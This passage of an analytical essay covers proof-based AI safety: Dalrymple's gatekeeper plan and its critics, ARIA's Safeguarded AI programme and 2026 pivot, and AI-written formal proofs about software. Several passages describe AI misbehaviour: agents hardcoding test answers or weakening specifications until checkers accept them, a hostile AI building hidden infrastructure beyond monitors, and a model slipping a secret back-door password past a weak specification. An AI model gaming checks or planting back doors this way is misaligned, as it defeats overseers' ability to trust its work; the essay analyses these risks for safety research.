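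This reply works for systems with well-tested equations and errors of a known size, but not for a virus in a human body or a rumour in an election. Dalrymple comes close to admitting this in his criteria for early demonstrations. Scientists must already broadly agree on how the system works and be able to measure it in enough detail, and its outcomes must not depend too sensitively on the starting conditions. His critics' hardest examples fail at least one of these tests.

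### Harm without a formula

Tegmark and Omohundro suggested that machines for making DNA should come with a proof that they can't produce anything dangerous. Dickson replies that predicting the effect of a new virus would require simulating the virus and a whole human body for years. In 2022, one of the most advanced simulations of its kind covered 20 minutes in the life of a single, deliberately simple cell, while a human body has about 36 trillion cells. Hatfield-Dodds thinks that such a proof would take roughly a thousand years of progress in microbiology.

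One reader called this a straw man, because the proposal was to stop machines from making certain known pathogens. That is far easier to specify, since a program can compare each order with a list of forbidden sequences, and a proof can establish that the machine never makes anything on the list. The reply therefore succeeds for the listed pathogens, but a newly designed virus could pass the check. People worry about DNA synthesis in large part because AI might help someone design such a virus.

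Misinformation is even harder to specify. As Dickson points out, a genuine photograph can mislead people when someone posts it out of context, so the harm depends on the audience as well as the content. Dalrymple planned to have groups of affected people deliberate about specifications and acceptable risks. Their deliberation could settle whether the grid's limit should be 1 in 10,000 or 1 in a million, but it wouldn't produce a formal definition of "misleading".

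Software has the same problem, even though computers are fully understood. Another reader in the discussion accepted that a program could come with a proof that it behaves as its author intended, but asked how anyone could prove that it never triggers an undiscovered bug in a database server elsewhere on the internet. The specification would have to cover every way every other system can break.

Omohundro answered that engineers can prove that a particular piece of infrastructure withstands a defined class of attacks, for example that a chip never leaks its secret keys, instead of proving that an AI is harmless. The specification then describes one system that its owner controls. I find this his most convincing reply, and ARIA's programme later moved in the same direction. However, this approach protects only what somebody has verified. When a reader objected that a hostile AI could build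 its own infrastructure in a hidden place, Omohundro agreed that this was potentially a huge problem.

Young argues in *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety* that the limits on specifying correct behaviour are fundamental as well as practical. Part of the case is a proof that even simplified versions of the problem of a system checking the meaning of its own behaviour are NP-complete. This supports the argument less than it may seem to, because network verification is also NP-complete, yet verifiers settle every ACAS Xu task in the annual competition. Dickson's objection, that nobody knows how to write the specification, doesn't depend on computing time.

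### Unreliable measurements, and the wrong machine

A correct world model also needs correct data. Dickson notes that *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* mentions the difficulty of getting such data only in a footnote. For comparison, he describes how scientists at Google spent years mapping about a millionth of a human brain, which produced 1.4 petabytes of data and still needed correction by hand.

Grid operators have a milder version of the problem. Meters are imprecise, and in low-voltage grids only some of the junctions have one. If the meter on line A may read up to 2% too low, the gatekeeper can treat a reading of 196 megawatts as the limit instead of 200. Dalrymple also proposes a monitor that compares incoming data with the world model and raises an alarm when they disagree. Both measures need enough sensors with errors of a known size. They can't help with a line that has no meter, or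 with false readings that agree with the model.

A correct proof may not describe the machine being used. Dickson writes that a buyer can check the mathematics but has no simple way to tell whether the circuits in the box match those in the proof. The user of an online chatbot can't inspect anything. Dickson concludes that such proofs would need continuous physical inspections, which AI companies are unlikely to accept.

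The grid operator can largely avoid this by owning the checker and the connection to the battery. In the programme's later plan, *Safeguarded AI*, Ammann treats the same issue as a research problem for proofs that pass between organisations. Ammann points to tools such as zero-knowledge proofs, which let one party show that a statement is true without revealing the private information behind it, but accepts that much work remains.

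### Could better AI close the gaps?

Dickson and Omohundro also disagreed about how much AI would help. Omohundro expected AI systems to prove theorems at the level of a human PhD by 2026. Dickson agreed that AI would probably help with proofs, but not with models and specifications, which experts had already worked on for decades. He thought major help would arrive only with superintelligence, when it would be too late.

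Omohundro was right about proofs and, if anything, too cautious. The two refutations of the Exponential Time Hypothesis described earlier, from OpenAI and from Anthropic's Claude, both have proofs in Lean. But this progress on proofs doesn't answer Dickson's point about models. An AI can use a proof checker to find out at once whether a proof is correct, and can try again as often as necessary. No program can check a model of human society in this way. Models of a grid fall somewhere in between, because engineers can compare their predictions with years of measurements.

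Hatfield-Dodds raises a different objection, that people may not want to use verified systems. He likes the idea of AI writing verified software, but doubts that such software can match machine learning at the tasks machine learning does best. He also doesn't think the world can get by with AI that only builds tools, since anyone can write a loop that keeps asking a tool for the best next action.

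Dalrymple had tried to answer this kind of objection with game theory. In his model, governments and companies decide whether to keep an agreement to use superhuman AI only inside systems with proven safety limits until the world has adequate defences against rogue AI. If the defences take too long, or the safeguarded systems deliver too little of the value of unrestricted AI, each gains by breaking the agreement. If the defences take less than 15 years and the safeguarded systems deliver more than 5% of that value, each does best to keep the agreement as long as the others do. He put the prevailing view at about 30 years and 3%, and hoped that a successful programme would change it to 13 years and 6%.

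The 5% threshold is surprisingly low. Only players who consider unrestricted AI very dangerous would give up most of its value, so in the model a demonstration can have an effect only if players already share a good deal of concern. A gatekeeper could still be useful to a single grid operator without any agreement, but it could protect against powerful AI in general only if nearly everyone took part.

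### ARIA's £59 million test

Dalrymple got the chance to try his plan at the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which the British government set up to fund risky research. TNW's *‘British DARPA’ to build AI gatekeepers for ‘quantitative safety guarantees’* (2024) reported the programme's launch in April 2024, with a budget of £59 million out of the agency's £800 million. ARIA compared the guarantees it wanted with those in nuclear power and passenger aviation. By the end of the programme, it hoped to show that a safeguarded AI could beat existing methods on both performance and robustness in at least one narrow field.

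Dalrymple divided the work into technical areas, and gave each one a sceptical claim to disprove:

- Technical Area 1, scaffolding, would disprove the claim that nobody can formally specify safety in the real world. It would produce a common language for world models and specifications, along with a proof checker.
- Technical Area 2, machine learning, would disprove the claim that AI with proven safety can't compete. It would adapt frontier models to write world models, search for proofs and train controllers that a verifier can check.
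- Technical Area 3, applications, would disprove the claim that nobody would use the result, by getting an organisation to run such a system in practice.

The machine-learning area was the largest single commitment. In June 2025 ARIA published a call for proposals, *Safeguarded AI* (2025), offering £18 million, nearly a third of the whole budget, to one organisation. The recipient had to be a British non-profit with excellent security and at least £3.6 million from other sources. Companies and universities could take part only by creating a separate non-profit. The deadline was 1 October, and the work was to run from the start of 2026 to the end of 2027.

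ARIA (2024) had set aside £5.4 million for a first phase of applications work with ten teams, and planned £8.4 million for a second. Under the 2025 call's schedule, ARIA would choose two to four fields by July 2026, and the teams would deliver products or real pilot deployments by the end of 2027.

### Why ARIA changed course

ARIA never awarded the £18 million. In *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), an ARIA interview published on 28 November, Dalrymple said he had come to think the agency would probably reject every applicant. When he mentioned this to colleagues shortly before applications closed, ARIA's chief technology officer asked whether they should just stop. Dalrymple and the chief executive agreed.

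ARIA then made further cuts, announcing on its *Safeguarded AI* page that the second phase of applications would not go ahead as planned and that the remaining work would focus on cybersecurity. Existing projects could finish. Dalrymple became an adviser, and Nora Ammann, who had helped run the programme since before it began, replaced him as director.

Ammann's new thesis of May 2026 gives two reasons for the change. General-purpose models had improved faster than expected, so ARIA moved the £18 million into tools that any such model could use. International agreement on gatekeepers had also become less likely to come in time, so the programme would try to make society more resilient instead.

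The first reason is convincing for part of the cancelled work. By late 2025 it made little sense to pay a new organisation to teach models to write proofs when every major AI company was improving its models anyway. But that organisation was also supposed to show that a controller with proven safety limits could outperform one without them. Faster progress in general models doesn't show whether this is possible, and the cancellation left no single team responsible for finding out.

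The second reason affects a central part of the original plan, because Dalrymple's game theory depended on broad agreement. ARIA adds that progress had disproved one of its assumptions, that AI with dangerous uses might not become openly available. Once anyone can run such a model, gatekeepers protect people only from AI whose operators choose to install them. Verified software, the new focus, protects its users against the attacks its proof covers, whatever other people's AI does.

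The new thesis keeps the programme's end date of 2027 but renames its parts, so "Technical Area 2" in a document from 2025 means something entirely different from "Technical Area 2" in one from mid-2026:

| Original name | What happened | Name since May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Technical Area 1: Scaffolding | kept, with more money and a wider scope | Technical Area 1: Tooling |
| Technical Area 2: Machine Learning | cancelled | none |
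| Technical Area 3: Applications | redirected, starting with cybersecurity | Technical Area 2: Applications |

Ammann still lists energy grids, supply chains and medical devices as later applications. She describes a possible system with a main controller, a run-time monitor and a backup controller, along with a proof about how the three behave together. This is close to the original gatekeeper. Her plans for scientific models are more modest. In fields such as climate and epidemiology, where causes are uncertain, the aim may have to change from proving a model correct to proving it consistent, which concedes a good part of Dickson's case.

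She also expects people to shift their attention to specifications and assumptions, because that is mainly where mistakes can remain once AI agents write the proofs and a small program checks them. Part of the toolkit is therefore meant to help people find edge cases and hidden assumptions before they rely on a proof.

### What the funded projects produced

The results so far are mostly theory and preparation. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page on tooling lists 22 theory projects, many of them in category theory, the mathematics of how structures fit together. Together, the projects were to produce a dissertation-length definition of the languages for world models, specifications and proofs. The 2025 schedule called for a full version by September 2026, after which software teams would turn it into a working system.

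In April 2026, Matteo Capucci and David Jaz Myers, who each lead a funded theory project, published *Compositionality of Lyapunov functions via assume-guarantee reasoning*, which is on Ammann's reading list. In assume-guarantee reasoning, engineers prove that each part of a system works as long as its neighbours stay within agreed limits, then combine the proofs. This could matter a great deal for stability certificates, because the drone proofs in the section on controllers stopped at eight variables and a national grid has many thousands. The paper is theoretical, and a grid operator would still have to find a certificate for each part.

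The application team on pharmaceutical supply chains, led by the start-up HASH, interviewed more than 80 people in the industry. ARIA reports that the team built mathematical models of supply-chain processes and identified the most promising uses for safeguarded AI. It is now working with industrial partners to build and test them. This is useful groundwork and roughly what a first phase should deliver, but it doesn't yet include a proved controller.

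The project closest to the grid example is SAGEflex, at the University of Oxford. Electric cars, heat pumps and home batteries could together give Britain as much flexibility as several large power plants, but there will be millions of them, too many for one central computer to direct. PSAL Oxford's *ARIA SAGEflex* explains that learning algorithms could coordinate these devices, but that network operators won't adopt the algorithms because they lack safety guarantees. The project set out to build test problems and a training platform, and then extend the platform to ARIA's gatekeeper workflow.

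PSAL Oxford lists two main outputs from 2026. One is a method for training large numbers of devices to cooperate while taking the network's limits into account. The other is a learned controller that quickly adjusts an AI data centre's power use to help keep the grid's frequency steady. Both could be valuable to a grid operator, but the project lists no proof about either and no working gatekeeper. ARIA cancelled the second phase of funding, which was meant to turn the best applications into products.

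## Proofs about software written by AI

The kind of gatekeeper that Dalrymple planned for power grids already exists for some software, and software is the field ARIA turned to when it cut back its programme. A language model writes a program, or takes an existing one, and supplies a proof that the program meets a specification. The model can stay unverified because a small trusted program checks each proof. If the proof is invalid, the checker makes the model try again, as Kleppmann (2025) notes in *Prediction*. Software suits this approach better than a power grid does, because the world model only has to describe a processor or a programming language, which engineers can do precisely.

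### From specification to checked proof

*AlgoVeri* (2026), a benchmark of classical algorithms, divides a verified program into a specification, an implementation and a proof. A function that sorts a list of numbers shows how they fit together:

1. The specification says that for every list a, the function returns a list b that is in ascending order and contains every number exactly as often as a does.
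2. The AI writes the code. To sort a list, the function sets the first number x aside, sorts the rest, and inserts x into the result. To insert x into an ordered list, it puts x in front if the list is empty or x is no larger than the first number, y. Otherwise it keeps y in front and inserts x into the remainder.
3. The AI writes a proof that inserting x into an ordered list gives an ordered list with x added. This is clear if x goes in front. If y stays in front, the remainder is a shorter list, so we can assume that the insertion works there (this is proof by induction). Every number in the remainder is at least y, and so is x, so the whole list is in order. Sorting consists of repeated insertions, which proves the specification for lists of any length.
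4. The AI writes these steps in the language of a proof assistant such as Lean or Rocq. The assistant's core program, its kernel, confirms that each step follows from earlier ones by a fixed rule.

Suppose the AI's code mistakenly dropped x whenever x equals y. The list (2, 2, 1) would become (1, 2), which is in order but has lost a 2. There would be no valid proof that the code meets the specification, so the kernel would reject any proof the AI submitted.

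The kernel doesn't check whether the specification is any good. If the specification for sorting a list a into a list b required only that b be in order, a program that always returns an empty list would satisfy it. If b also had to be as long as a, a list of zeros would pass. Even if every number in b also had to come from a, the program could turn (3, 1, 2) into (1, 1, 1).

Dafny and Verus, two tools for writing verified programs, automate much of the proof. The programmer adds "ensures" clauses, which state what must be true of the result, and a solver tries to prove them. However, users have to trust the solver, which is much larger than Lean's kernel.

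### What such proofs used to cost

People wrote the specification, code and proof of seL4, the operating-system core described earlier. *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025) gives the effort as 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof for 8,700 lines of C, or 23 lines of proof per line of code. The 31 person-years given earlier are for somewhat more code. The proofs for the compiler CompCert are eight times as long as the compiler, according to Dafny's *The Cost of Bugs and of Verification* (2025).

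DARPA tested such proofs in its High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems (HACMS) programme, which began in 2012. Teams rebuilt the software of a quadcopter and an unmanned Boeing helicopter around seL4 and other verified components. Security testers who started with control of an unverified part of the helicopter's software could not take over the flight controls. This was good evidence that the proofs kept attackers out, but few companies would pay as much for proofs as seL4's had cost.

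Language models began to reduce the work of formal proof in 2025. Galois, a company that specialises in formal methods, found in *Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It* that Claude Code could complete many complex proof steps alone but still needed an expert to direct it. In July of that year, proving one property of the Monad blockchain, that every accepted transaction can pay its fees, still took four person-weeks, according to category.xyz's *finding bugs that frontier models miss*.

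By September 2026, Claude could work largely autonomously for days. In Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026), it wrote a complete Lean proof of the theorem in 11 days, with 13 million lines and 29,500 intermediate results. Mathematicians had been working on a Lean version since 2024. The theorem can be stated in one line: no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ for any whole number n greater than 2. A mathematician can check that the Lean statement matches this and let Lean's kernel check the 13 million lines, but software rarely has such a short specification.

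### Turning fuzz tests into proofs for 123 libraries

In October 2026 Anthropic and the company Theorem applied this ability to ordinary software. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reported that Claude had proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. Three of the 15 authors had earlier worked on proofs about neural networks. Jason Gross and Rajashree Agrawal had proved how accurately tiny transformers find the largest number in a list, and Nicholas Carlini had certified image classifiers.

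The team avoided writing 123 specifications by hand by automatically converting fuzz tests into formal specifications, according to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), a Russian news report. Fuzz tests run a library on huge numbers of random inputs to find crashes. The libraries already had such tests because they belong to OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that runs them on open-source software.

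According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the proofs show that for every input under 64 MB, the compiled test program exits normally, without a crash, a memory-safety error or a failed assertion (a check written into the code that turns out false). There are more than 2<sup>500,000,000</sup> such inputs.

Claude wrote the proofs in Rocq, and Rocq's kernel checked them. The proofs are about machine code for RISC-V, an open processor design, so nobody has to trust the compiler or rewrite the libraries in a special language. OpenNET reports about 180 million lines of proof in total. The proof for a binary of 18,000 instructions took about 600,000 lines, or about 33 per instruction.

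The work took a few weeks. Even if all 15 authors had worked on it full-time for a month, that would be little more than one person-year, though building the underlying tools may have taken longer. But comparing this with seL4's 20 person-years makes the new method look better than it is, because the seL4 team proved that the code does exactly what its specification requires, whereas most of Claude's proofs show only that a program doesn't fail in certain ways.

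Claude also found and patched hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed. One was a buffer overflow in libexpat, a library for reading XML files, where certain inputs make the program write past the end of its allotted memory. Attackers often exploit such errors. A proof for a patched library covers only the patched version, so users benefit once they install it.

The proofs leave a good deal uncovered:

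- They apply to 239 entry points, the places where fuzz tests call the libraries. A function that none of these tests reaches may still contain bugs.
- Claude could not prove the property for every target it tried. Anthropic is publishing the specifications of the failures, along with the proofs for targets that needed no changes.
- The model assumes a single-threaded program with all its libraries built in, a fixed amount of memory and a processor that works correctly.
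- Most computers and phones don't use RISC-V. They run different machine code, compiled from the same source, and the proofs don't cover it.

The property is also weak in the same way as "the output is in order". A decompression library that returned an empty file for every input would satisfy it, unless the fuzz test contained an assertion about the output.

Claude also produced two proofs of the stronger kind. One shows that the Linux kernel's version of zlib, a compression library, conforms to the published standard. For the other, Claude wrote a Rust interpreter for part of Python and used Verus to prove that it follows the behaviour of CPython, the standard interpreter. That behaviour is hard to specify because Python has no precise written definition, as Andrews and Zhang (2026) explain in *Formalizing CPython*. The team therefore ran more than 1.7 million random programs on both interpreters,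 and the results agreed in 99.95% of cases. The remaining 850 or so involved known edge cases.

Anthropic sells Claude, so it has an interest in these results, but anyone can check the published proofs by running Rocq. It is harder to check that the models of RISC-V and Linux are accurate and that each specification matches its fuzz test. Anthropic has published these trusted components too and invited others to examine them.

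### Signal, x86 and code already in service

Less than three weeks later, Google DeepMind published proofs about libsignal, the reference implementation of the protocol behind the Signal messenger. *AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, 2026) describes proofs of several security guarantees, including that someone who steals today's keys can't read earlier messages (forward secrecy) and that a conversation becomes secure again after such a theft. The proofs cover unmodified machine code for AArch64, the processor family in most phones.

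An AI agent drafted the specifications under human guidance, and other agents wrote about 6.5 million lines of proof. A proof counted only if Lean's kernel accepted it against the approved specification. The proofs depend on about 26,000 lines of specifications and processor rules that somebody has to trust. This is about 1/250 the length of the proofs but three times the length of seL4's code.

*Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) reports a comparable proof for a complete Linux program on x86, the processor family in most servers. Zellic, a security company, and its partner V12 believe it is the first. Leip notes that x86 is much harder to model than RISC-V.

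Large companies already run verified components, though people wrote the best-known ones. Amazon's cryptography software includes s2n-bignum, a library of assembly routines with machine-checked proofs. The Linux kernel also includes verified cryptography (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026, *The proof is in the spec*). In November 2024, Amazon Web Services launched a contest with the Rust Foundation to verify Rust's standard library (Rust Foundation, *How the Rust Standard Library Verification Contest Scaled Past Manual Proof Engineering*).

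AI now writes similar components from scratch, though so far only as experiments. kirancodes.me's *who watches the watchers* describes lean-zip, a version of zlib that ten agents built and verified. Verified Garbage (2026) is a cryptography library that language models wrote in assembly for six instruction sets. Its Lean proofs show that each routine computes the right result and takes the same time whatever the secret key is. If the running time depended on the key, an attacker could work out the key by measuring it.

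| Project | Who wrote the code | Where the specification came from | Who wrote the proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| seL4 | people | people | people |
| 123 libraries | open-source developers, with patches by Claude | automatic conversion of existing fuzz tests | Claude |
| libsignal | Signal's developers | an AI agent guided by people | AI agents |
| Verified Garbage | language models | Lean definitions of standard algorithms | language models |
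| CPython (Andrews and Zhang) | CPython's developers | Claude, with a second agent as reviewer | Claude |

The proofs for libsignal and the 123 libraries came after the software was in use, so no release depended on them. They are still closer to practical use than most of the neural-network proofs in earlier sections, because many people run the code they cover.

### How often models succeed

Benchmarks give a better idea of the success rate than showcase projects do. In *A benchmark for vericoding* (2025), models received a formal specification and had to write both the code and the proof. They succeeded on 82.2% of the problems in Dafny, 44.2% in Verus and 26.8% in Lean. Verus is harder than Dafny partly because its programs use fixed-size integers, so the proof must rule out overflow. The paper attributes the low score in Lean mainly to models having seen far more mathematics than verified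 software in that language during training.

Models score much lower when they also have to write the specification. In VeriContest, a 2026 benchmark, they must write complete verified Rust programs. *Verified but Vacuous* (Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues, 2026) cites single-attempt scores on VeriContest's LeetCode problems of 5.5% for GPT-5.5 and 1.9% for Claude Opus 4.7. The paper's own seven-agent system, built on Opus 4.7, reached 7.8%. The problems differ from those in the 2025 benchmark, so specifications account for only part of the gap. OpenAI and Anthropic have since released much stronger models, which would probably score higher.

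### Wrong specifications and empty proofs

Programs can have a high verification rate without being shown to be correct. Vempaty and colleagues reproduced a published method in which a language model writes a program in Dafny, which is then converted to Python. On HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, Dafny accepted 99.1% of the programs that Opus 4.7 wrote. But 94.7% of the accepted programs had no ensures clause, the part that states what a program's result must satisfy. For those programs, Dafny had proved little more than that they were well formed and would finish running. The expected results appeared only in statements that Dafny assumes are true during verification and tests when the program runs.

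Only 1.9% of the accepted programs had an `ensures` clause that referred to a named specification. This figure understates the share of useful proofs, because a clause can state a complete requirement without referring to anything else. But that share can't exceed 5.3%, because the other programs had no `ensures` clause. The method's example prompt had no `ensures` clause either, so the model was probably copying the example.

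Vempaty and colleagues designed their own system to reject programs without such a reference. Even so, 11.5% of its verified programs on one Rust benchmark and 14.8% on VeriContest failed hidden tests. The researchers illustrate the likely cause with a function that should return the largest number in a list. If the specification requires only that the result not be negative, a program can return 0 for the list (5, 3, 7) and still pass verification.

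A specification can also be impossible to violate. Tolmach and Klaus give an example from FaithformBench, a 2026 benchmark. Researchers asked an AI system to translate into Lean the deliberately false claim that if 3ˣ = 5, then 3ˣ⁺² = 51. The correct value is 9 × 5 = 45. The system's translation declared x to be a natural number, but no natural number satisfies 3ˣ = 5. Anything follows from an impossible assumption, so Lean would accept a proof of the false claim.

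AI systems often write formal statements that pass a checker but don't match what they are meant to describe. Tolmach and Klaus cite a study in which 89.5% of an agent's translations of graduate-level mathematics compiled in Lean but only 60.5% were faithful. They also describe a test in which Claude had to write a formal model of etcd, a distributed database. Claude essentially reproduced the model from the original paper on etcd's algorithm. That model passed every check but had little to do with etcd's own code. The formal models that leading AI systems wrote in that test scored nearly 100% on syntax but about 46% on agreement with the real program.

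Tolmach and Klaus work for Runtime Verification, a company that sells expert help with this problem, but Vempaty and colleagues' measurements support their conclusion. Training can make the problem worse, because developers who reward an agent whenever a checker accepts its proof also reward it for weakening the statement until it is easy to prove.

### Checking what the proof is about

The simplest remedy is an automatic filter. Vempaty and colleagues check for a reference to a named specification, which takes less than a hundredth of a second, but a meaningless specification still passes if it has a name. VeriContest therefore turns each specification into a program and runs it on correct and incorrect answers. For the largest-number function, testing the answer 0 for (5, 3, 7) would expose the weak specification. This method catches only errors that someone thought to test for.

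Similar tests can compare a formal model with the software it describes. Andrews and Zhang had Claude copy functions of CPython into Lean line by line, and tested each copy against real Python on tens of thousands of inputs before trying to prove anything. A second agent then had to approve the work. By November 2026 it had accepted 4,071 functions, and the project covered 16% of CPython. The proofs are about the Lean copies, so they may not hold for the real interpreter if the tests missed a difference. The work also produced 418 bug reports, which are useful even if the copies are imperfect. About 55 of them describe faults that can crash Python or corrupt its memory.

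AI reviewers are not enough on their own. Tolmach and Klaus cite a study of specifications for Verus in which AI judges missed a quarter of the failures. At Succinct, a cryptography company, people reviewed the statements by comparing the English theorems from a paper side by side with their Lean versions. Succinct's *An Experiment in Formal Verification with Claude* reports that writing the trusted statements was harder than writing the proofs. The effort also exposed an error in the original paper, which had claimed that one of its protocols provides a stronger form of privacy than it does.

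*PDD Kit* (Lavaee, Philipose and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way for ordinary programmers to review specifications. The prototype, from GitHub and Microsoft Research, asks a team questions about what the software should do and records the answers in a plain-language document, for example that only administrators' accounts receive administrators' access tokens. Two people must approve the document. The system then translates the requirements it can into a Verus specification, proves that the code meets it, and tests the remaining requirements. If requirements contradict each other, the team has to decide which one to change. This focuses people's attention on decisions a checker can't make, but the translation into Verus can still go wrong, and a busy team may approve the document as carelessly as it approves code.

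### What verified code can do for AI safety

The strongest safety argument for this work is that it helps defend software against attack. AI systems can now find and exploit software flaws for little money, and a proof that a library has no memory errors holds against every attacker, including an AI that nobody understands. This applies Omohundro's reply to Dickson, though an attacker can still steal a password or persuade an employee to hand it over.

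Proofs can also prevent some cheating on coding tasks. An agent may pass ten tests of a sorting function by storing the ten expected answers. That program can't be proved to sort every list, so the agent must write a real sorting function or fail. This safeguard works only if the agent can't change the specification or tamper with the checker. DeepMind meets the first condition by counting only proofs against an approved specification.

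These proofs give no evidence about the model's aims. A model that intended harm could write a flawless sorting function, and a proof would confirm only that the function sorts. The model could also write code that does harm in ways the specification doesn't cover. A login program that accepts a secret second password can run on every input without a crash or a memory error, so it would satisfy the property that Claude proved for the 123 libraries. A specification that only the correct password opens an account would rule out this back door, but somebody would have to think of including that requirement.

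Proofs also cannot cover work that has no formal specification, such as medical advice or a research plan. Even in programming, Lavaee and colleagues leave people to decide what the software should do and what makes it pleasant to use.
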